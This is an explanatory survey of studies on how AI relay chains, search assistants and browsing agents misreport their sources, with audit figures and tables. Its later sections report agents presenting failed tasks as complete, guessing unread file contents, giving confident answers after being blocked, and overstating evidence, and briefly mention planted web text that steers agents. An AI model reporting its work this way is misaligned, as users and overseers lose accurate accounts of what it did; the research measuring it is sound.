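In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and kept everything in English. Each step was a separate call to the model, with no memory of earlier steps. They told the model that the text came from an AI agent and asked it to share "the important parts" with the next agent. After 100 steps, they asked it to share the result with a human reader. They ran every chain 100 times.

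The first text was a 195-word news article written for the experiment about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number settled at about nine.

| Kind of detail | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| The city's name | 100% |
| The city council | 50% |
| Dates | 35% |
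| The result of the council's vote | 30% |
| People's names | 25% to 50% |
| Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges and the project's duration | Under 25% each |

Quantities such as the project's cost also lasted well. Hedges and claims disappeared most easily, half of them after a single step.

The final versions were only about 50 words long, but they were denser than the original article, with about 18 tracked details per 100 words compared with roughly 13. Much of the loss is therefore what any severe shortening would cause. Unlike the Thai translations, the final versions mostly left things out instead of replacing them with something false.

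The result for hedges is also weaker than it looks, because the article had only two: a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", and a statement that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", which is hardly a hedge. Counting details can't support Ghafouri and Ferrara's suggestion that claims lose their qualifications and arrive sounding more certain.

Their second experiment measured certainty directly. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very cautious ("remains speculative") to absurdly confident ("mathematical fact"). Certainty scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all were near 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. Scores rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points for the cautious texts and fell by 1.3 to 2.6 for the confident ones. In the medical paraphrases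 of Belem and colleagues, by contrast, certainty kept rising over five rounds. But those sentences were often cautious to begin with, and certainty also rose in the cautious texts here.

Other experiments tested texts with several points of view. In a balanced article on data privacy, an average of 0.91 out of three perspectives remained. The count relied on keywords, so it may have missed perspectives that were reworded. All the articles acknowledged trade-offs at the start, and 59% still did at the end. The model often turned "some people think this and others think that" into a framework with numbered considerations.

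When a single text containing four arguments about a policy went through a chain of models, the arguments rated as more persuasive kept 25% of their key phrases and the weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well. The weaker arguments survived much better when each went through a chain alone. A city that relays public comments together through such a chain might keep both sides of a debate but lose the less obvious reasons on each side.

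Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each expressing one strong emotion, and had another model identify the main emotion at each stage.

| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After the final version for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

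An anxious post about a move stayed anxious through 100 relays between AI agents, but a single rewrite for a human reader then removed most of the anxiety. In 55% of cases, the rewritten post was hopeful. Friends of someone terrified about moving might therefore read a cheerful account of it. The prompt for the final rewrite didn't ask for a positive tone, so the model seems to have added one when writing for a human reader.

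### How readers judged the results

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people to read either the original or a version that had been through the whole chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. The second group did well on questions about the project's cost (78%) and public support (88%), but almost nobody knew how many jobs it would create or which councilman opposed it. Those two of the four answers had disappeared from the text, so poor memory was probably not the reason.

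People could often tell that something was wrong with the relayed texts. They found the library article less informative and an emotional post less genuine. Their agreement that a text on campus speakers presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for the library project and for inviting the speaker did not change significantly, but readers of the relayed speaker text were less confident in their view.

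The sweetener texts were different. Readers gave these ratings, again from 1 to 7:

| | Cautious text, original | Cautious text, relayed | Confident text, original | Confident text, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Appropriate confidence | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share it | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

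Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relaying makes content seem more authoritative while removing substance. Their evidence on credibility comes from two texts about one topic, both of which the researchers had deliberately made extreme, so readers may have been right to prefer a moderate version. A better test would start with a text whose caution fits the evidence and see whether people still prefer the relayed one. Although readers found the relayed texts more credible, they were no more willing to use sweeteners after reading them.

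### Why different texts end up alike

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes the end point of such a chain as an attractor, a state that repeated rewriting drifts toward from many different starting points. The idea comes from research on human culture, in which psychologists have passed stories along chains of people since the 1930s.

To find an attractor, they plot a property of the texts at the end of a chain against the same property at the start, and fit a straight line:

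> final value = I + s × starting value

Here, I is the value where the line begins and s is its slope. If the slope is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole process leads to a fixed value, which is the attractor's position:

> position = I / (1 − s)

The attractor's strength is 1 − s. A strength near 1 means the starting text hardly matters, and a strength near 0 means the text mostly keeps its original character.

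Suppose one text starts with a certainty of 2 and ends at 4.2, while another starts at 7 and ends at 4.7. The slope is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, and the intercept, I, is 4.0. The attractor is at 4.0 / (1 − 0.1), or about 4.4, and its strength is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The sweetener chains behaved much like this.

Perez and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks, and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Every combination had an attractor, which isn't very surprising because any slope between −1 and 1 counts as one. The attractors were strongest when models were asked to continue a text, weaker when they were asked to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were asked to rephrase it without changing the meaning. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to almost nothing.

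The attractors, meaning the states the texts drifted toward, depended on the model. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. Training a model to follow instructions also moved some attractors, so developers partly determine where texts end up, probably without intending to.

Repeated paraphrasing can settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased texts 15 times in a row, and the results soon began to alternate between a few versions. Switching models or prompts along the way only slightly disturbed the pattern.

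*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarizes mathematical models of learning that offer one explanation. When each learner sees only what the previous one produced, the chain drifts away from the evidence and toward what the learners already expected. If that applies here, 4.4 may just be how Gemini normally writes about sweeteners, and a chain about smoking and lung cancer might settle much higher. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a single topic, so their experiment can't show whether 4.4 is specific to that topic or a universal level of AI confidence.

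### Are these chains realistic?

A browser may translate a foreign article before a chatbot summarizes it, and a search answer may draw on a page that AI helped to write. Ghafouri and Ferrara imagine a report that one model condenses, another rewrites and a third reformats for a new audience. Nobody deliberately passes a news article through 100 models, and most chains probably have only a few steps. Longer ones are plausible where AI agents work in teams and hand unfinished tasks to each other.

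It is also fair to object to the prompt, since asking for "the important parts" is asking for a summary, and a model that drops the share of undecided residents is doing what it was told. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) shows how much such wording matters. It repeated an experiment in which 15 agents had relayed a message fairly accurately, but removed the instruction to be "as accurate as possible", and the agents no longer relayed the message accurately.

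But telling models to keep everything doesn't solve the problem, since the models that left out the lorry driver had been told to preserve all the original meaning. The phrase also can't explain why anxiety turned into hope at the last step, because it wasn't in the final prompt.

The objection about length is weaker, since the first few steps often do the most damage. Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested this with document editing in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). A model might, for example, split a set of accounts into separate files by category and then merge them again. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original. They ran ten such pairs of edits in a row on documents from 52 professional fields and scored how much of the content remained intact, with 100 as a perfect match.

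| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first two edits and 0.6 in its last two. A short chain therefore avoids most of the total loss, but the loss per edit is highest at the start. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and the best ones of late 2026 probably do better still. These scores come from editing, so they don't carry over to summaries.

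A model that scored well after two edits didn't always score well after 20. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Someone choosing a model for a long chain of edits would therefore have to test it on one.

One remedy is to give every model the original text along with the latest version, so that a later step can restore what an earlier one lost. This takes more computing, and it isn't possible when different companies run the steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara include retrieval, which could supply the original in this way, among the remedies that researchers have yet to test on their chains.

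## How accurately do AI search answers and news assistants report their sources?

One of the largest tests by journalists suggests that misreporting by search assistants was still common in 2025. It ought to be rarer than in a relay chain, where later models never see the original text, because a search assistant fetches the relevant pages just before it answers.

In May and June of that year, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories. The questions came from real audience searches and were not designed to cause errors. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. 271 journalists rated more than 3,000 answers.

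The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of answers to the shared questions had at least one significant problem, such as an error that could materially mislead a reader. With minor problems included, the figure was 81%. The table shows the significant problems, and most of its percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| | Any problem | Sourcing | Facts | Direct quotes | Context |
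|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |
| All except Gemini | 34% | 18% | 18% | 9% | 14% |

The quotes column covers only answers that contained a quotation. An answer counts as inaccurate if it has a factual error or a misquotation, which brings the overall rate for accuracy to 20%.

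Gemini produced 57% of all the sourcing failures. Without it, the rate of sourcing failures falls from 31% to 18%, and the share of answers with at least one significant problem falls from 45% to about 34%. But Gemini had the fewest answers with significant factual errors, so its main fault was that readers couldn't check its answers.

### Missing links and changed meanings

Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. It credited a source incorrectly or in a way that couldn't be verified in 54%, usually with a phrase like "according to Radio France" and either no link or a link to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that the prompt was partly responsible, because it asked for a broadcaster's sources and Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using them. People who ask a question without that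 request would presumably see fewer of these credits.

Of the answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content, 15% misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy or misquotation. In 6%, the assistant added an opinion that a reader could have mistaken for the broadcaster's. The 15% figure is lower than the headline figure but comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because a missing link makes an answer hard to check without misreporting the source.

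Some of these changes are serious. One source reported that researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters in 2024, had enough information to investigate 29 of them, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 disasters analysed. Both 25 and 219 appear in the source, but using the wrong total lowered the share from 86% to 11%.

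Perplexity altered a trade union leader's quotation about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but keeping the quotation marks. Copilot stated as fact a politician's opinion that NATO offers the best security guarantees in modern history. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

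Other inaccurate answers may have accurately reported an outdated source. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The 20% accuracy figure therefore mixes answers that distorted a source with answers that relayed an old one.

The rates also depend heavily on the question. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

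### Have assistants improved?

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own answers can be compared across the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the organizers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for assistants.

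The gains were uneven. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the share with too little context fell from 22% to 13%. The share of inaccurate answers fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. Gemini's rate of sourcing failures hardly changed and was 47% in the second round.

Older tests suggest how bad AI search tools once were at citing news. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight of them, *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*. According to Aral and colleagues, the tools cited the wrong news source 60% of the time, and Grok did so 94% of the time. The test measured whether the tools could name the right source, not how well they conveyed an article's meaning.

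Stanford HAI's audit *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found much better results. For two weeks in February 2026, researchers asked six models about details in the same day's reporting from six regional BBC services. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7%. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when the models had to write their own answers.

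When a model found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. More than 70% of the errors came from finding nothing relevant or from using a different source on the same subject. One question concerned India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi service had put at 7%. The model answered 10%, faithfully reporting an English-language industry site that said 10% to 12%, but the user was asking about the BBC's report.

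This happened most often in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five services. The models understood Hindi well enough, but their search systems tended to return English pages. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

The models were also easy to mislead. When the researchers added one false detail to a question, GPT-5 answered correctly only 19% of the time and Grok 4 70% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false details but answered correctly only 55% of the time. A reader who half-remembers a story is quite likely to ask such a question.

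### Google's AI Overviews

The broadcasters left out AI Overviews because Google often didn't show them for current news questions. Xu and colleagues examined these overviews in their spring 2026 audit of trending searches. They had Grok 4.1 Fast compare each of the 98,020 atomic claims with the text of every page cited by its overview, and give the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | What it means |
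|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states the claim directly |
| Vague | 4.4% | The cited pages support it only in broader terms |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages disagree with each other |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page addresses it |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that count as unsupported. About 4.1% of all claims were contradicted or had conflicting evidence. One overview, for example, described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

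The label "omitted" is confusing because it refers to claims in the overview that are missing from the cited pages. One overview said Coachella festival tickets were available on AXS, a ticketing website that none of the cited pages mentioned. This counts as a hallucination even if the claim is true. The audit didn't measure what the overviews left out.

The audit is also generous in counting claims it labels "vague" as supported. In one such case, an overview gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars, but the only page that mentioned such a time was referring to the 2025 ceremony. If vague claims counted as unsupported, the unsupported total would be 15.4%.

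Other features of the method raise the figure. Xu and colleagues could not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14.2% of the citations. More than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Weather searches caused a different problem because Google took temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, while the researchers often saved the cited pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. This is why the saved pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category. Some of the remaining 5.3% may also be false alarms, so that figure isn't quite a minimum.

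The model's labels seem reliable. Two people checked 100 of them and agreed with 98. The other two labels were too lenient.

About 11% of claims lacked support, but the average overview had about 13 claims, and 58% of the overviews checked had at least one unsupported claim. The 58% is the fairer figure to compare with the EBU's 45%, which is also a share of answers. The two still measure different things, because the EBU's journalists looked for significant problems, while Xu and colleagues counted every unsupported detail, however trivial.

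Google replied that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and run extra searches in the background. The first point is weak because the audit compared each claim with all of the cited pages. If Google used pages it didn't cite, the claims might be true, but readers couldn't trace them.

### Do AI answers rely on worse websites?

In the audit of AI Overviews, source quality and faithfulness were barely correlated (about 0.045), so citing better websites would not necessarily make the answers more faithful. Researchers also disagree on whether AI answers use worse sources than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the ordinary results on the same page. A few months earlier, Aral and colleagues found fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones in AI answers than in traditional search.

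| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of credibility | Categories from the Media Bias/Fact Check database | A score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings |
| Searches | A fixed set of 12,000, run in 2024 and 2025 | Trending US searches in spring 2026 |
| Location | 243 countries | United States |
| AI answers compared with ordinary results | Less credible | More credible (0.732 and 0.645) |

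Xu and colleagues suggest that broad categories may be too coarse. Their score gives Reuters 1.000 and the *New York Times* 0.859, while a broad category might treat the two as equal. But a coarse scale usually blurs a difference instead of reversing it, so the choice of searches and the date probably also matter.

Social media could explain part of the disagreement. Social platforms, video platforms and sites such as Reddit supplied 41.4% of the ordinary results in the later study but only 14.2% of the pages cited by overviews. Facebook scores 0.407, so links like these lower the average for ordinary search. A database that mainly rates news outlets may not reflect this difference. Scoring the same links with both measures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

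Both studies can be right about variety, where they also seem to disagree, because an AI system can spread its citations across many sites that are all popular. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites. Xu and colleagues found that the five most cited sites received 20.0% of the overviews' citations, compared with 39.1% of the ordinary links.

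### When the source is propaganda

An assistant can repeat a propaganda site accurately and still misinform its user, so tests with false stories measure whether its answers are true. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

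On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six corrected the premise. The AI summaries above search results also debunked most of the stories they covered, but less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries usually debunked them, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

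NPR also compared these tools with ordinary search results. A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Even with this lenient standard for links, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries failed more often, though they might have compared better if the standard for links had been stricter. The samples were small, especially for Bing, which showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions.

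Some answers gave a false source as well as a false story. Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. *Le Point* had never published the claim, which came from a fake video with the magazine's branding. The answer included a warning that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, where a reader who stopped early would have missed it.

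These results are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's earlier ones because the tests were different. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a NewsGuard test with ten tools, three kinds of prompts and topics that included health and companies. The EBU cites another NewsGuard finding, that the share of questions chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

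In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots on more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber, which appears to be describing the same report.

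Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the sensitive topics. But some answers gave outdated rules as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. Scientific summaries can overgeneralize in the same way, and here the error could lead someone in Scotland to follow English rules. Asking every day also showed that a chatbot's answer could change, which a one-off test can't detect.

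### How much weight can the audits bear?

AI companies can fairly object that these audits tested old products. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the free default before the results came out. The 45% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of assistants in late 2026.

Newer models still have this problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. The study also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure includes bias and the choice of sources, so it depends more on the researchers' judgment.

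Repeating an old test may also exaggerate progress, because a company can fix its answers to the published questions without improving its answers to others. After NPR shared the failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Google also objected that the propaganda questions were rare and unlike normal use, which is a good reason not to treat the failure rates as typical.

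A bigger weakness is that the broadcasters did not have journalists or members of the public answer the same questions, so their study can't show whether people would have done better with the same sources and time. Journalists also misreport sources. NPR reported that a small fraction of the unsupported claims in the audit of Google's overviews were fabricated and that the rest lacked citations. But in the audit, 37% of those claims met with contradictory or conflicting evidence, and the others had citations that didn't address them.

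The practical alternative to an AI assistant is often an ordinary search. NPR included that comparison, as did the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that chatbots and internet search improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. An assistant can therefore misreport some of its sources and still be about as useful as a search.

The EBU's members have a stake in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences, lose visitors when people stop clicking through, and want regulators to act. Their journalists also judged how assistants had handled their own employers' work. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and differences in how strictly the journalists judged probably explain some of that gap.

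The study had some protection against bias because the journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer, and project teams checked the evidence for every significant problem. Examples like the 219 disasters don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI companies. Many of the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks they normally use against AI companies, which gave the assistants better access to their articles than usual.

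The universities have no such stake, but their audits can't confirm or refute the finding that 15% of answers misrepresented a broadcaster's work. The Stanford questions covered exact names, places and figures. In the broadcasters' study, ChatGPT said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when the source suggested he lacked "preparation". A multiple-choice question about names and figures would not pick up that change.

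## What changes when an AI agent does the browsing?

A search assistant usually answers within seconds, but a browsing agent can take many minutes to return a report. By late October 2026, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers on a cheaper plan. Neither article shows how often people have an agent read something for them.

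### One request, step by step

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family with children aged 5 and 2 would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The table shows how meaning can get lost at each step. The note-taking example is made up, and the others come from the study. The last column assumes that the user gets only a report with links.

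| Step | What can go wrong | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the searches | The agent assumes that the family lives outside Washington State, where residents can get a different price | Only if the report lists the assumption |
| Choosing pages | It uses a site other than the official one | Partly, because a link shows the page it chose but not the ones it passed over |
| Reading | On a recipe site, it doesn't scroll down to the section it needs | Only by opening the page and looking for what is missing |
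| Keeping notes | It records one price from a page where the price depends on the day | No, because the notes stay in the agent's log |
| Writing the report | The estimated youth price goes into the total | Only if the report calls it an estimate |

Magentic-UI shows its log, with a description of each action and screenshots. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

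### Citing pages without opening them

An agent can cite a page it has barely read. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined the logs of two models that had each written 65 research reports using web search. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Each model opened no pages for more than two thirds of its reports.

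Luna worked almost entirely from the excerpts in its search results, whose median length was 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. An excerpt that short may well contain a study's main finding but not its limitations. The user sees the same link whether or not the agent opened the page.

### Failures that the report leaves out

An agent may also try to open a page or file, fail, and then report success. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define an unfaithful report by comparing two yes-or-no judgments, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One is whether the agent's log supports the conclusion that it completed the task as requested. The other is whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. A report is unfaithful when:

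> completed, judging by the log < completed, judging by the report

Under this definition, an agent that can't open a spreadsheet is faithful if it says so, or if it uses a different source and discloses the switch. It is unfaithful if it guesses the contents and presents the task as done, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

The researchers tested two small open models with three kinds of instruction. The table gives the share of runs that ended in an unfaithful report.

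| Instruction | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the task and don't give up easily | 80.9% | 57.9% |
| Neutral | 73.6% | 57.9% |
| Report any limitations | 33.1% | 37.7% |

The researchers deliberately included tasks that the agent could not complete, so these rates don't show how often failures go unreported in everyday use. Asking for honesty clearly helped, but about a third of the runs still ended with an unfaithful report.

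Xu, Song and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activity. When it found a high risk of an unfaithful report, software prompted the agent to check its claims against its log. This cut the rates to between 9.8% and 19.7%. Users can't add such a detector to a commercial agent because it needs access to the model's internal activity.

More capable commercial models also carry on after hitting a dead end. *AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) reports 37,927 runs of four agents, using models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about 1,056 businesses. When an agent hit a dead end on the business's own site, it still answered about 99% of the time. In one run, the site of the software company HashiCorp blocked the agent twice. The agent then searched the web seven times, ended up on two competitors' blogs, and still gave a confident answer.

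In 15.9% of answers about businesses whose sites were hard for agents to read, the agent said it couldn't get access. That understates how often agents disclosed a failure when one occurred, because they managed to read many of those sites.

The answers left out facts more often than they got them wrong. Answers built only from a business's own site got 4% of the requested facts wrong and left out 29%. Other answers about the same businesses got 6% wrong and left out 45%. The researchers work for ora, which rates how easily agents can read websites, so they have an interest in showing that readability matters. Accuracy was almost the same for the easy-to-read and hard-to-read sites as groups, at 51.7% and 49.8%.

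### Who wrote which part of the page

A web page often has several authors. A hotel's page may contain an advertisement, a map and a booking form, all inserted by other companies' software as the page loads. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, argues that a model reading such a page as plain text or a screenshot cannot reliably tell the site's content from anyone else's. In a hypothetical case, an advertisement on the hotel's page calls a nearby restaurant the best in town, and the agent reports that the hotel recommends it.

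The browser's own records would only partly solve this. In September 2026, Iqbal loaded the home pages of 1,270 websites and used extra software to record which company's code had created or changed each element, such as a button or a block of text. The browser's standard records wrongly attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. At least one such error occurred on 86% of the pages.

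The test measured the browser's records, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports credit the wrong author. The 58.7% also isn't quite a share of misattributed text, because an element counts as third-party even if outside code changed only how it responds to a click. Its words may still be the site's own. The method also treats whatever the site's own server sends as trusted, which would presumably include customer reviews stored there.

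Iqbal's proposed system, INTACT, uses the improved authorship records to limit what an agent can click or type, but never shows them to the model. To help someone reading a report, an agent would also have to include this authorship information in the report.

### Pages written to influence agents

Some people write web content to change what agents report. Finder and colleagues describe an industry that advises businesses on how to get AI systems to recommend them. Much of this is ordinary marketing, but some is meant to deceive. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading pages lead research agents to false conclusions. Finder and colleagues mention another experiment, in which agents cited planted text in 38% to 51% of their reports.

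As with propaganda sites, comparing the report with the cited page won't expose a planted claim that the agent repeated accurately. The user would have to find an independent source or recognize that the page is untrustworthy. Some planted text contains instructions for the agent instead of false information. According to Iqbal, OpenAI has conceded that this problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

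### How well do the reports match their sources?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
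| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually find a source that looks suitable, even when it doesn't support the claim.

More searching made the agents' reports less faithful to the pages they cited. With a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported 78.6% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

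These scores may be too low. The method applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the citation may not belong to. It also checks each link separately, so a claim that combines facts from two pages can fail both checks.

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions results ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment reports could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November.

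An agent can also cite the wrong source for correct content. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct ways to make chemicals but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

A report can overstate its sources even if every claim has a citation that supports it. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. A smoothed report combines its evidence into a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. One report, for instance, stated that a way of training AI across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data, when the sources showed only that it reduces the problem.

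To measure smoothing, the researchers had one AI agent search the cited pages for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An LLM judge then compared the conclusion with all the evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treated a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. The table covers five of the seven systems, on the largest of the four question sets.

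| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because, in a sample of 73 claims, a human annotator gave a 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. Still, this disagreement alone can't explain a lead as large as Gemini's.

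Smoothing became much less common when the models had the full text of the cited pages and were told to match their claims to the evidence. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped less. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) also found that the share of a small agent's claims supported by their citations rose from 45% to 58% when the agent saw more of each source. An agent may therefore do better to read a few pages thoroughly than to sample many.

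Many research agents consist of several models that pass notes to one another, so they can have the same problem as the relay chains. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the source of errors in three open-source systems by comparing each model's sentences with the material it had received. In a system called MS-Agent, models that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, while in Nvidia's AI-Q, models that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%.

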